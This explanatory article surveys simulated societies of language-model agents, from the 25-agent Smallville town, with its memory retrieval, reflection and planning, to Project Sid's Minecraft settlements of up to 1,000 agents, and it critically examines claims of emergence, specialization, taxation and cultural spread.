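# Simulated societies of hundreds to thousands of language-model agents

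## What a simulated society of language-model agents is

A simulated society of language-model agents is a population of software characters that share a virtual environment and can observe or address one another. A large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives, produces each character's behavior. Researchers built the best-known early example, a town of 25 agents, in 2023. Populations have since grown much larger. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the population of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment, at over two million.

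Social scientists want such societies because they allow experiments that nobody could run on people. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) mention testing a universal basic income and simulating a hurricane striking a city. They advise treating the results as hypotheses to test in the field, since findings about agents may not carry over to people.

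### One agent, one step

An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to choose its next action, usually with a stored memory and a set of permitted actions. The model retains no information between calls. Ordinary code, which engineers call the harness, stores any memory, writes the prompt (the text sent to the model) and turns the model's answer into an action.

John Lin, a pharmacist in the simulated town in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), is an example of how the parts work together. The researchers first wrote a paragraph in English saying that he keeps a pharmacy, loves his family and has a son, Eddy, who studies music theory. The program then split the paragraph into separate memories. At 4:56 p.m. game time, John is home early from work.

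The step starts with an observation. The game server sends each agent a description of whatever is within a fixed visual range, and John's program receives a description of Eddy taking a short walk. The program stores this as a time-stamped line of plain English in a growing list called the memory stream.

That list soon becomes too long to fit in a prompt, so the program has to choose from it. It gives every memory three scores:

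- Recency falls by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. A memory that has lain untouched for a day keeps about 89 percent of its recency.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model supplied when the memory was new. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The program turns both into lists of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between them.

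The program rescales each score to between 0 and 1, adds the three with equal weight and keeps the highest-scoring memories that fit. For John, it searches for memories about his relationship to Eddy and what Eddy is doing. The resulting summary mentions that Eddy is John's son, has a composition to write for class and likes to walk in the garden while thinking about music.

The program then calls the model to decide what John does. The prompt contains a sketch of his character, the time, the observation, the summary of his memories, and a final question about whether John should react and how. The model's answer is that he could ask about the composition. The program revises John's plan for the rest of the day and calls the model once more for his words: "Hey Eddy, how's the music composition project for your class coming along?" Eddy's program treats this greeting as a new observation and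 runs the same loop to produce a reply.

That small exchange took roughly half a dozen model calls before Eddy answered, and such calls add up when populations reach the thousands. "John likes" and "John decides" are shorthand. Park and colleagues compare their agents to animated Disney characters, which aim to be believable, and don't claim that the agents have genuine agency.

### Societies, teams and panels

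An agent society is a population of language-model agents that share an environment and can observe or address one another. No single task determines every step. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), an early survey, similarly requires a society to be "open, persistent, situated, and organized". The organization lasts while individual agents come and go.

Two other uses of language models resemble a simulated society but support quite different conclusions. One is the panel of simulated respondents, in which a researcher writes a thousand voter profiles, gives each to a model and records its answer to a poll. *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) classes this as individual simulation because the respondents never interact. No answer depends on the others, so a panel may reveal something about opinions but can't show how a group behaves.

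The other is the team, in which a handful of agents with expert roles pursue one goal, such as writing software or reviewing a paper. Mou and colleagues call this scenario simulation. These agents do interact, but they do so because the system makes them. Li and colleagues stress that the designer has already chosen the roles, the order of turns and the way the task divides. If the team produces working code, much of the credit may belong to that designer. In an open society, agents don't have to read each other's messages or build on them.

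The line between team and society is blurry in practice, and van Duijn and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree. Their borderline case is AgentVerse, a problem-solving system with recruited experts and four fixed stages. Its agents volunteered help and gave way under peers' criticism, although nobody had designed them to. Open societies also always contain some design, such as the paragraph someone wrote to describe John Lin.

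### Before language models

Before language models, researchers spent decades simulating societies with agents that followed a few hand-written rules. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, scattered 138 counters of two kinds over a board of 208 squares and moved any counter if fewer than half its neighbors were of its own kind. Neighborhoods started out about evenly mixed, but by the time no counter had reason to move, an average of four-fifths or five-sixths of a counter's neighbors were of its own kind, far more than the half that the rule required. Epstein and Axtell (1996), in *Growing Artificial Societies*, built Sugarscape, a landscape where each agent goes to the richest patch of sugar in sight and eats. Adding seasons produced migration, and adding a second good and allowing trade produced a market. MIT Technology Review reported that wealth came out heavily skewed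 in run after run. Simple local rules can thus generate large patterns that are not written into them. But these agents could not talk, and *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) notes that the older models barely capture communication that depends on context and wording. A language model adds open conversation and a broad knowledge of how people behave, learned from text.

Where a simple rule is enough, a language model mostly adds expense. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) took Schelling's model and had a language model judge which neighbors were similar to one of the agents. The proportion of satisfied agents changed over time as it had before, but the simulation cost much more to run. One agent among about 320 could hardly have changed the outcome, so the experiment is better evidence that a language model adds expense than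 that it leaves behavior unchanged.

Knowledge of society is the more troublesome addition. Schelling's counters held no information about segregation, so the clusters had to come from the moves. A language model's training text, by contrast, is full of descriptions of towns, taxes and elections. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that when its agents settle on a norm, the norm may have arisen from their interaction, or the model may simply have retrieved it from that text.

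### Emergence and four other terms

Emergence means a group-level pattern that no prompt, role or rule specified in advance, such as Schelling's clusters. In *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, Epstein (1999) argued that explaining such a pattern requires growing it in a simulation: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." He did not claim that growing a pattern is enough to explain it. A well-known mathematical procedure draws a convincing fern, but it draws the tip, then a few outer branches, then a bit of root, which is not how ferns grow. A simulation can likewise end up looking like a society while getting the process wrong.

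A claim of emergence needs a list of what the designers supplied. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives such a list for a simulation of 18 agents over 30 rounds. The designers supplied two family clans, six agents without kin, and a rule for sharing pooled goods, but did not specify the division of labor.

Ji and colleagues' main result is about specialization, meaning lasting differences in what agents do, measured from their actions or stated goals. An agent labeled "farmer" that never farms has not specialized. In each round, every agent divided its labor among three resources, and the division soon settled. The score for how firmly it had locked in leveled off at 0.972 when skills were balanced and at 0.985 when each group had an advantage in one resource. The balanced case is more interesting because in the other case the designers had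 already made the groups good at different jobs. They also found that cooperation concentrated within families, but this is weaker evidence of emergence because the families existed from the start.

An institution is a rule or body that outlasts single conversations and changes behavior, such as a tax law or a voting procedure. If agents elect a mayor and then behave as they did before, the mayor's office is not an institution. Institutions can also be designed in advance rather than emerge from the agents' interactions, since a tax written into the starting conditions can change behavior too.

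A convention is a shared choice among equally good options, such as a common name for an object or the side of the road to drive on. Because neither side of the road is better, drivers cannot reach agreement by each working out the right answer alone. They have to respond to one another or start with a shared bias. Agents that run on the same model may start with such a bias, all leaning toward the same name before they interact.

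Collective intelligence is the strictest of the five terms, because it comes with a test. Li and colleagues write it as an inequality:

*g*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, *I*) > max(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ)

Here *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the results that the *n* agents get when each works alone on a task, *I* is the interaction structure (who can read and answer whom), and *g* is what the group produces. The group must score higher than any member does alone. Suppose five agents take an exam separately and score 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. If they then confer and submit a joint paper that scores 58, they beat their average of 50 but don't meet the requirement, because the best member scored 60.

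A hundred agents use far more computing than one, so a fair comparison should also give the single agent a matching budget, perhaps a hundred attempts. Van Duijn and colleagues call for matched budgets and warn that beating a single query to a model does not establish collective intelligence.

Li and colleagues add the condition that the group must succeed without a predefined hierarchy or protocol. This suits their question of whether intelligence arises spontaneously in an open society, but it would rule out almost any laboratory, human or artificial. For judging whether a group of agents does better work than its members, the inequality is enough, with a separate note of who designed the group. The test also needs a task with a score, so it can't be applied to a town whose inhabitants chat and run errands, even if the town shows a lot of emergent behavior.

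### How many agents?

The population size, N, is the number of agents in a run. Headlines usually cite this figure, but it can mislead because some agents may be idle. OASIS, a social network simulator, supports up to a million agents, but not all of them are active all the time. If 1 percent of a million agents act in a given hour, the society has 10,000 participants that hour.

Agents may also be unable to perceive one another. John Lin's program receives only what lies within his visual range, and on a social network an agent can respond only to the posts it reads. If each of those 10,000 agents reads twenty posts, it receives output from at most twenty others. Li and colleagues observe that *n* agents that never read each other's output are equivalent to *n* independent agents. Such a group is like the panel of survey respondents, however many agents it contains.

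Some members of the population may not be full language-model agents. Calls to a model cost money and take time; van Duijn and colleagues tell their students that even three active agents of the kind in the 25-agent town are a computational challenge. In OASIS, some actions therefore involve no model call. Other designs reach large populations with surrogates, which are statistical or small-model stand-ins that are cheaper to run than a full agent. A surrogate may be good enough for counting how many people commute by car, but one that cannot argue is a poor way to study whether agents can argue one another out of a mistake.

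A reported population of a million can therefore mean a million agents in the run, a much smaller number that are active and able to reach one another, or an even smaller number that run on a full language model.

### Do more agents achieve more?

These distinctions matter in practice because an AI developer can run thousands of copies of one model in parallel and can use them for research as easily as for anything else. This raises the questions of whether a large population of agents achieves more than its members would alone, and whether we can learn this from a simulated society.

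Both points are open to doubt. Copies of one model have all learned from the same text and may repeat one error a thousand times, whereas people in a crowd have different educations and experiences. Giving the agents different memories, tools and assignments could offset this, though how much would have to be measured. The simulated societies also mostly imitate everyday life, where there is no right answer to find. But a large group of agents doing research would have to read one another's results, agree on terms and notice mistakes before they spread, and researchers can look for these behaviors in a simulated town or social network.

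## 2023: a town of 25 agents

In 2023, Park and colleagues put 25 agents in a town called Smallville and ran the simulation for two game days. All the agents used the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Smallville is a two-dimensional game world in the style of The Sims, a video game about running characters' daily lives. It has houses, a college dorm, a park, a bar, a cafe and a few shops.

The program stores the town as a tree, in which the cafe contains a counter and the counter contains a coffee machine. Each agent has its own partial copy, covering the places it has seen, and the copy can go out of date once the agent leaves. To carry out an action, the program describes the places the agent knows in English and asks the language model which building suits the action, then which room, then which object. The model also determines how objects change. When Isabella Rodriguez, who runs Hobbs Cafe,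 makes an espresso, the program asks the model what happens to the coffee machine, and the machine's state changes from "off" to "brewing coffee".

### Scoring a memory

As a formula, the retrieval score from John Lin's example is:

*score* = *a* × *recency* + *b* × *importance* + *c* × *relevance*

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1. For each kind of value, rescaling sets the lowest among the candidate memories to 0 and the highest to 1.

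In this invented example, Isabella is discussing her Valentine's Day party, and her program compares two memories. One is that her friend Maria offered to help decorate, last retrieved 24 hours ago. The other is that the refrigerator is empty, last retrieved an hour ago. Across all her memories, raw recency runs from 0.786 (untouched for 48 hours) to 1, importance from 1 to 9, and relevance from 0.2 to 0.8. Each cell gives the raw value and then the rescaled one.

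| | Maria offered to help | The refrigerator is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.887 → 0.47 | 0.995 → 0.98 |
| Importance | 7 → 0.75 | 3 → 0.25 |
| Relevance to the party | 0.74 → 0.90 | 0.32 → 0.20 |
| Score | 2.12 | 1.43 |

Maria's offer scores higher, although it is the older memory. If Isabella were about to cook dinner instead, the rescaled relevance might be 0.10 for Maria's offer and 0.95 for the refrigerator memory, and the refrigerator memory would score higher, by 2.18 to 1.32.

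A memory's raw recency score falls so slowly that it is still at 79 percent after two days without being accessed. Rescaling stretches that narrow range to run from 0 to 1, so recency can count for as much as relevance even in a two-day run.

### Reflection and planning

With retrieval alone, the agents were poor at drawing conclusions. When the researchers asked Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, whom he would choose to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang because Wolfgang appeared in the most memories. Wolfgang was a dorm neighbor Klaus often passed but hardly talked to.

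Park and colleagues' remedy was reflection, a step in which the model draws general conclusions from an agent's recent memories. The program adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a reflection when the total passes 150, which happened two or three times a day. It shows the model the 100 latest memories and asks for three questions that can be answered from them, such as what Klaus is passionate about. The program then uses each question to search the memory stream. The model writes five insights from the results and cites the memories behind each one.

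The program then stores the insights in the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them. After Klaus had reflected on his own dedication to research and Maria's, he chose Maria. But because the stream holds the agent's inferences alongside its observations, a mistaken inference can affect later ones.

Planning keeps an agent from taking actions that each seem sensible at the time but make for an absurd day. Without a plan, Klaus ate lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1. So each morning the program prompts the model for a rough plan of the day in five to eight parts, based on the agent's description and a summary of the day before. It splits these parts into hours and then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes, filling in the detail only for the near future. Eddy Lin's detailed plan for an afternoon of composing, for example, included a snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05.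 The program also stores plans in the memory stream and rewrites them when an agent reacts to something, as John did when he saw Eddy.

### The party and the election

At the start of the run, only Isabella knew about the party and only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor. After two game days, Park and colleagues interviewed all 25 agents. Thirteen, including Isabella, knew about the party, and eight, including Sam, knew about his candidacy. For each agent that said it had heard the news, they found the conversation in which it had learned it, so none of these claims was a hallucination.

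They describe no similar check on the agents that answered no, and some of those answers may have been wrong. Rajiv Patel, a painter, said in the believability interviews that he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the town in *Infected Smallville* and found that the original interview method, which summarized a few memories before answering, often lost important information. They instead used up to 1,000 raw memories, and counted who knew of the party by reading the memories directly. The original counts of thirteen and eight are probably best read as minimums.

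Isabella's invitation reached twelve agents, and five came. Three of the other seven said they had conflicts. Rajiv, for example, was busy with an upcoming show. The remaining four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

Acquaintance grew much faster. Park and colleagues counted two agents as connected if each knew of the other, and computed the density of the network, meaning the connected pairs as a fraction of all possible pairs:

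*density* = 2*E* / (*n*(*n* − 1))

where *E* is the number of connected pairs and *n* the number of agents. Twenty-five agents make 300 possible pairs. Density rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to 222. Only 6 of the 453 answers about knowing other agents, 1.3 percent, were hallucinations. But knowing of someone is a low bar, and the measure can't separate a friendship from a single chat in the park.

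### What the researchers planted

The researchers gave Isabella the idea for the party, along with its place, date and hours, and wrote Maria's crush on Klaus into her description. The modest coordination that followed was unscripted. Isabella spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating and asked Maria to help, and Maria invited Klaus that night. For guests to arrive at the cafe at 5 p.m., Isabella had to mention the party, and the guests had to retrieve the invitation a day later and fit the party into their plans.

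The talk about the election owed more to the design. John Lin's opening description says that he and his colleague Tom Moreno are friends who like to discuss local politics, so when the two discussed Sam's chances, they were following a habit the researchers had written. Joon Sung Park, the lead researcher, said in Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), "We didn't design anything at a societal level." That is fair if it means that no rule spread the news, but the researchers did design the friendships, workplaces and interests through which it spread.

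The figures also come from one two-day run, so it is hard to know how much of the result was luck. Choi and colleagues ran three pairs of simulations with a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini. The two towns in each pair had an identical February 13, except that agents in one read an article about a swine flu epidemic before bed. In the towns with the article, an average of 1.33 agents other than Isabella were at the cafe during party hours, though the runs differed considerably. These agents also talked less and spent less time in places such as the park and the cafe. In a single extra run, an article about diabetes did not have the same effect. Attendance therefore depended on what the agents had read, which is evidence against the idea that the software would bring guests to any party.

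### What the judges rated

Park and colleagues tested the architecture with an ablation study, repeating the interviews with parts of the memory switched off. The 25 questions covered self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections; one was "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?" For comparison, the researchers paid online workers to watch a replay of an agent's life and answer the questions as that agent.

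Each of 100 judges watched a replay, read five answers to each of five questions, and ranked the answers by how believable they were. TrueSkill, a rating system that Xbox uses for players, turned the rankings into scores.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human role-players | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

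Under TrueSkill's default settings, a three-point lead, like the one reflection gave, means winning about seven comparisons in ten. Every difference in the table was statistically significant except the one between the human role-players and the agents with no memory. That near tie suggests that the human baseline was weak. Park and colleagues had to replace four of the 25 workers' sets of answers because those answers failed a basic check, and they say that the workers do not represent the best that people can do.

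In the ablation study, the stripped-down agents never ran in the town. They only answered questions, using memories that the full architecture had collected over the two days. Park and colleagues reasonably say that this probably understates the value of each part, because a weaker agent would have done worse over those two days. It also means that nobody tested whether the party would have happened without reflection.

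The judges rated believability, not whether the agents got anything done. An agent that accepts an invitation and then stays home can still give a believable interview. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Objectively Benchmarking Social Intelligence for Language Agents at Action Level*, kept the town and its agents but scored what happened. They gave one agent a task, such as holding an art exhibition in the park, and placed it among 10 to 12 others that knew nothing about the task. The score was the number of agents that turned up at the right time and place, divided by the number expected, with a filter to exclude passers-by.

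Isabella's party would have done well on this measure, since five visitors counted as full success in the exhibition example. But across 30 kinds of task, even GPT-4, a stronger model than the one used in Smallville, had trouble. Adding a planning module aimed at the task helped substantially, so the difficulty came partly from the program around the model.

### Where the town went wrong

Some failures happened because agents didn't know how places work. They entered shops after closing time, and as they learned of more places, some began having lunch at the bar. They also walked in on one another in a dorm bathroom meant for one person, presumably because dorm bathrooms usually hold several. Park and colleagues suggest relabeling it a "one-person bathroom", which would probably work, but the designers would then have supplied the norm.

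Agents also had odder memory failures, recalling only part of an event or adding false details. Tom recalled that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but wasn't sure that there was a party. Isabella knew of Sam's candidacy but added without basis that he would make an announcement the next day. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbor Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a fact about the 18th-century economist that came from the model's training text. These embellishments are small, but agents get news from conversation and have no way to tell which details are false.

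The agents were also too polite and agreeable. Mei Lin greeted her own husband formally and ended a chat by saying it was good talking to him as always. Other agents suggested that Isabella turn her party into a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and she rarely said no. She later said she was very interested in literature, although that interest was not part of her character. Park and colleagues suspect the cause was instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a chatbot follow requests and answer courteously.

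The agents' excessive agreeableness is the most important of the failures for anyone planning a larger society. A human group might have one overly agreeable member, but Smallville's agents all ran on the same model and shared the tendency. It may explain some of their cooperation.

### What people expected next

Park expected the approach to scale. He told Stanford HAI, "If you create believable individual agents, collectively they should also behave like humans." He hoped to simulate large groups, for example to see how an online forum would respond to a new moderation rule before anyone imposed it on real users.

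The step from individuals to groups was a conjecture, because the judges had rated only individual agents and the two-day run had no human town to compare with. Later accounts often repeated the conclusion without mentioning the goals seeded in some agents at the start. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) describes the cooperation in Smallville as unprogrammed and spontaneous, then discusses the platforms of 2024 and 2025 with thousands to millions of agents.

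Cost made it hard to add more agents. Simulating two days took several days of real time and thousands of dollars in model fees. At the same price per agent, a town of 1,000 would have cost 40 times as much. Park and colleagues proposed running agents in parallel and building cheaper models for such simulations.

Researchers who reused the town mostly kept the cycle of storing observations, reflecting, planning and acting. Choi and colleagues also kept it but replaced some fragile parts around it. The original program asked the model whether two agents should start talking, yes or no, and small changes in the prompt could flip the answer. Choi and colleagues had the model give a score from 0 to 10 instead and used it as a probability, so a 7 meant a 70 percent chance of a conversation. They also found that without a strict answer format the model often produced unusable output. The program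 then fell back on a built-in default such as going to the park, so an agent's visit to the park might have come from this default rather than from the model's output.

*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024) also reuses the town's characters. Isabella is a server at Hobbs Cafe in a group of ten agents, three of whom are "norm entrepreneurs" whose role is to promote norms. She is one of the seven ordinary agents, but her description says that she dislikes smoking and always stops customers from doing it. If smoking at the cafe then dies out, her description is part of the explanation.

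Larger populations came quickly all the same: in 2024 Project Sid placed up to 1,000 agents in Minecraft.

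## 2024: Minecraft settlements of up to 1,000 agents

Project Sid was a series of simulations by Altera, a startup that the neuroscientist Robert Yang left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to run. The agents lived in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials from a world of blocks, craft tools and find food to survive. Yang announced the first simulations of more than 1,000 "truly autonomous agents", with an emergent economy, culture, religion and government, in a post on September 3, 2024 (reproduced in Dataconomy, 2024).

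In *Project Sid*, the technical report that followed, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) analyze much smaller populations. They write that they ran more than 1,000 agents at once, but that this overloaded the Minecraft server and left agents unresponsive at times. They based their analysis of culture on a single run of 500 agents instead, and their experiments on roles and taxes had about 30 agents each.

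| Subject | Agents per run | Length of a run | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 50 | About 4 hours | 1 with the social modules, 1 without |
| Roles | 30 | 20 minutes | 3 for each kind of village |
| Taxes | 29 | 20 minutes | 4 for each condition |
| Memes and religion | 500 | 2.5 hours | 1 |

A day in Minecraft lasts 20 minutes of real time, so the experiments on roles and taxes each covered a single game day.

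### The PIANO architecture

An agent that has to finish one thought before starting the next does badly in Minecraft, because a monster can attack while the agent is still planning. Altera also wanted people to play alongside its agents, and people expect quick replies. It therefore developed PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), a design in which ten modules run at the same time.

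A module is a program with one job, such as recalling memories, setting goals, talking or moving the body. Many modules are just a language model with a particular prompt. In an interview for *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* (Mitchell, 2025), Yang said that one module acts as the planner and another tries to work out what other agents are thinking. Some modules use no language model. The reflexes, for example, run on small, fast neural networks. The modules store all their information in a shared record called the agent state, which each module reads and updates at its own pace. A software library, Mineflayer, translates the game's internal codes into English, so the modules can exchange information in plain language.

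Running modules side by side creates a new problem: they can contradict each other. Ahn and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary agents. Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe, and she replies "Sure thing!" through her talking module. But her action module, which is a separate call to the model, selects "explore", and she walks away. Each module's output is reasonable on its own, but Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. Yang told Mitchell that people who played with the agents found such contradictions extremely frustrating.

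A single model call could produce both the words and the action. Ahn and colleagues rejected this because it would become unwieldy for an agent that also had to control its gaze, face and limbs. They added a module called the cognitive controller, which makes the important decisions for all the others:

1. The modules write what they have noticed, remembered or inferred to the agent state.
2. A filter passes a small part of this information to the controller.
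3. The controller makes one high-level decision, such as giving Bob the pickaxe.
4. The program broadcasts the decision to the other modules. The talking module puts it into words, and the skill module turns it into moves in the game.

Abby should now either agree and hand over the pickaxe, or refuse and go exploring. Ahn and colleagues don't measure how often an agent still says one thing and does another.

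Boredom is an example of what the filter does. As Yang described it, a number rises steadily while nothing happens and falls whenever a language model judges that something interesting has occurred. The controller doesn't see the number. When the number passes a preset threshold, the controller receives the message "You feel bored" and can choose something else to do.

The filter also gives the designers a lot of influence over how a group behaves. Ahn and colleagues note that they can make agents highly sociable by always letting social information through. Yang told Mitchell that Altera prompts its agents to be pro-social, though he added that they need little prompting because a model told it is human will act sociably anyway. The agents' general willingness to cooperate is therefore part of the design, not a result of the simulations.

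Another module, action awareness, compares an action's expected result with its actual result. It helps prevent hallucinations from compounding. For example, if an agent falsely claims to be eating a bagel, the claim can feed into later prompts until the agent believes it no longer needs food. To find out what the extra modules contributed, the researchers also ran a reduced architecture with only memory, skill execution and the controller.

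### How agents judge one another

Most of the group results depend on the social awareness module, which forms impressions of other agents and of how they feel. Ahn and colleagues first tested it in small scenes. In one, a character called Lila spoke to an agent affectionately, then with annoyance, then affectionately again. The agent's written impressions of her followed these changes only when it had the module. In another, a chef with a limited supply of food gave more of it to the hungry characters he thought valued him most.

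They then placed 50 agents with different personalities in a Minecraft world for about four hours to test whether agents could tell who was likeable. A language model rated each agent's likeability from 0 to 10 based on its written traits. It also rated the impressions that other agents had formed of it. Among agents with at least five observers, each additional point in the first rating went with an average increase of 0.37 points in the second. Without the social modules, the increase was 0.16 points.

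The ratings matched the "true" likeability scores more closely for agents that more of the others had got to know. The correlation rose from 0.65 when one observer was enough to 0.91 when the researchers required eleven, although only 18 agents had that many. Ahn and colleagues suggest that agents may have gossiped, or that individual errors may have averaged out. The slope stayed at about 0.37 throughout, as averaging alone would produce, so the result can be explained without assuming that gossip improved the agents' judgment. The "true" scores are also only a model's ratings of a few sentences of description. The experiment does show that agents can detect a personality written into another agent's prompt from its behavior, and that the social modules strengthen this effect.

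### Roles in a village of 30

For the experiment on specialization, the researchers placed 30 agents with identical traits in one village. Every agent preferred to work alone and liked to tell others what it was doing. Every agent also remembered where to find farmland, a pasture, a forest, a cave full of ores and the village square, and had the same goal of surviving and creating an efficient village.

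Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent's program called the language model to review the agent's current subgoal. The prompt contained the agent's traits, the village goal and summaries of what other agents were doing. After the run, GPT-4o read each agent's subgoals in overlapping sets of five and inferred a role from each set. For example, it inferred that an agent was a farmer if all five subgoals were about farming to secure the food supply.

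The agents sorted themselves into farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most of them kept their roles. When the researchers removed the social awareness module, the agents had similar roles to one another and kept changing them. To compare the villages, Ahn and colleagues used entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a population spreads over categories:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

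where *p*ᵢ is the fraction of agents in role *i*. If all 30 agents farm, the entropy is 0. If five agents take up each of six roles, it is about 2.6. Entropy was lower in the village without social awareness.

Identical agents with the same goal took up different work without being assigned roles. They did so only when they could form an idea of what the others were doing.

The persistence of the roles is weaker evidence, because the designers instructed agents to "Keep the same subgoal unless you don't have one or it's already been accomplished." An agent can hardly ever declare the task of securing a stable food supply finished, so a farmer that follows the instruction keeps farming. The instruction may not fully explain the persistence, since agents without social awareness did change roles. But Ahn and colleagues don't print the prompt those agents received, and it may have differed in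 more than the missing summaries.

The role labels are also rather loose. GPT-4o classed one agent as an engineer when its subgoal, five times in a row, was to develop advanced farming techniques, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that "farmer" would have been just as correct. The prompt forbade agents to become builders, because they couldn't build, but some were still classed as builders in the analysis. Five subgoals cover less than a minute of play, so a role in this experiment represents much less activity than a human occupation.

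Ahn and colleagues also looked at what the agents did. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, artists picked flowers, guards crafted fences, and fishers crafted rods and boats. Most actions were largely confined to one role. They reported relative frequencies, adjusted so that very common actions wouldn't obscure rare ones. The frequencies show that different agents did different things, but not how much of its time a guard spent guarding, or whether dividing the labor helped the village produce more food or tools.

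The researchers changed only the goal in two further kinds of village. One was to become a military society with strong defenses, and the other an artistic village with a thriving culture. Scouts and strategists appeared only under the military goal, and curators and collectors only under the artistic one. The agents had to turn a general goal into particular jobs, and they divided those jobs among themselves. But a language model could be expected to list these jobs if someone asked it who lives in a military or an artistic community.

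### A tax law and a vote

The tax experiment had 29 agents. Twenty-five were ordinary citizens who paid taxes and voted, three were influencers who campaigned for lower or higher taxes, and one was an election manager in a remote location. The designers wrote the tax law, the voting procedure and the citizens' occupations. Each run lasted 1,200 seconds:

- **0 to 600 seconds:** The law sets the tax at 20 percent of an agent's inventory. Every 120 seconds, the agents receive a signal and have 20 seconds to put their taxes in a community chest.
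- **300 seconds:** Citizens and influencers give their opinions of the constitution.
- **360 seconds:** The election manager turns these opinions into proposed amendments.
- **420 seconds:** The citizens vote yes or no on each amendment, or abstain.
- **480 seconds:** The votes are in, and a model call has rewritten the constitution to include whatever passed.
- **600 seconds:** All agents receive the new constitution, and five more tax seasons follow.

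Before the vote, citizens deposited about 20 percent of what they carried, as the law required. In the anti-tax run that Ahn and colleagues present in detail, the new law set a rate of 5 to 10 percent, and payments fell to 9 percent. When influencers favored taxes, payments rose.

The new rate of 5 to 10 percent came from the description of Thorin, one of the anti-tax influencers: "You think 20% is incredibly high and that it should be around 5-10%." The description of Lira, who campaigned on the other side, called for at least 25 percent. The agents contributed only what followed, as citizens moved toward the influencers' opinions, voted accordingly, and paid the amended rate.

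Thorin's figure could also have reached the ballot without his persuading anybody. Influencers submitted opinions to the election manager along with everyone else, and the manager had instructions to reflect all opinions in the amendments. The citizens still had to vote for his figure, but agents that run on a chat model tend to be agreeable, as Smallville showed, so a yes vote may not mean that Thorin's arguments had won them over. Ahn and colleagues don't report a run without influencers, which would have shown how the citizens voted on their own. Still, the results with pro-tax and anti-tax influencers were opposite, which is good evidence that the campaigning made a difference.

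This is the most careful part of Project Sid because it includes two control experiments. In the first, influencers could campaign, but the constitution was frozen, so they could not change the law. Tax payments stayed the same, which shows that citizens in the main experiment paid less because the written law had changed, not simply because Thorin had been telling them that taxes were too high.

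The second control used the reduced architecture, without the social, goal and grounding modules. The constitution could change, but payments rose afterward whether the influencers were for or against taxes. The influencers therefore needed some part of the full architecture to push payments in both directions. Because the researchers removed several modules at once, the experiment can't show which one mattered, or whether the reduced agents failed at persuading, voting or paying.

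The designers supplied the tax law, and the agents amended it. Ahn and colleagues included no police or penalties because law enforcement would have been too complicated to build. Yang told Mitchell that the agents paid anyway because the language model has the common sense to follow a law when there is one. A less flattering way to put this is that these models are trained to follow written instructions, and a constitution is a set of them. A harder test of whether the law had any force would be an experiment in which paying taxes kept an agent from something it needed.

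In several runs, the guard stayed behind to watch over the community chests while most citizens were away gathering resources outside the tax seasons. The designers had made this agent a guard, but it seems to have chosen what to guard itself.

### Memes and a religion among 500 agents

The 500-agent run started with 33 agents in each of six towns and another 302 scattered over the countryside. A language model generated the names and personalities of all but 20 agents, who were priests of Pastafarianism, a real-world parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. The researchers put all 20 priests in the town of Meadowbrook, where they made up most of the 33 original residents.

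Ahn and colleagues used the run to study two kinds of cultural spread. One was the spread of memes, meaning themes such as dancing, meditation or ecology that agents took up without being told to. A language model summarized the agents' goals over two hours and listed recurring themes, and the researchers counted how often matching keywords appeared. Ecology was popular in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater. Themes gained and lost popularity over time, and towns produced more memes per agent than the countryside.

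The differences between towns are suggestive but have several possible causes. Agents in Woodhaven may have got one another interested in ecology through conversation, or the random personalities may have given the town a few more nature lovers at the start. The agents also knew the town's name and that it stood in a forest, which could have led each of them to ecology separately. A single run can't separate these explanations, but repeating it with the same personalities shuffled among the towns would help. Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?* quotes the narrator of Altera's launch video as saying that the company ran such worlds daily and that "they're always different".

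Ahn and colleagues conclude that memes need a certain density of population to spread. At the start of the run, each town had one agent for roughly every 240 square blocks and the countryside had one for every 3,800, so the towns were about 16 times as dense. Memes plausibly spread differently in the two areas because agents in denser places talked more. But identifying a threshold would require runs at several densities between these two.

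The list of memes also includes "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome," the model's name for an error in which agents relied too heavily on certain resources. Identical agents can make the same mistake independently, so a theme that appears throughout a settlement hasn't necessarily spread from one agent to another.

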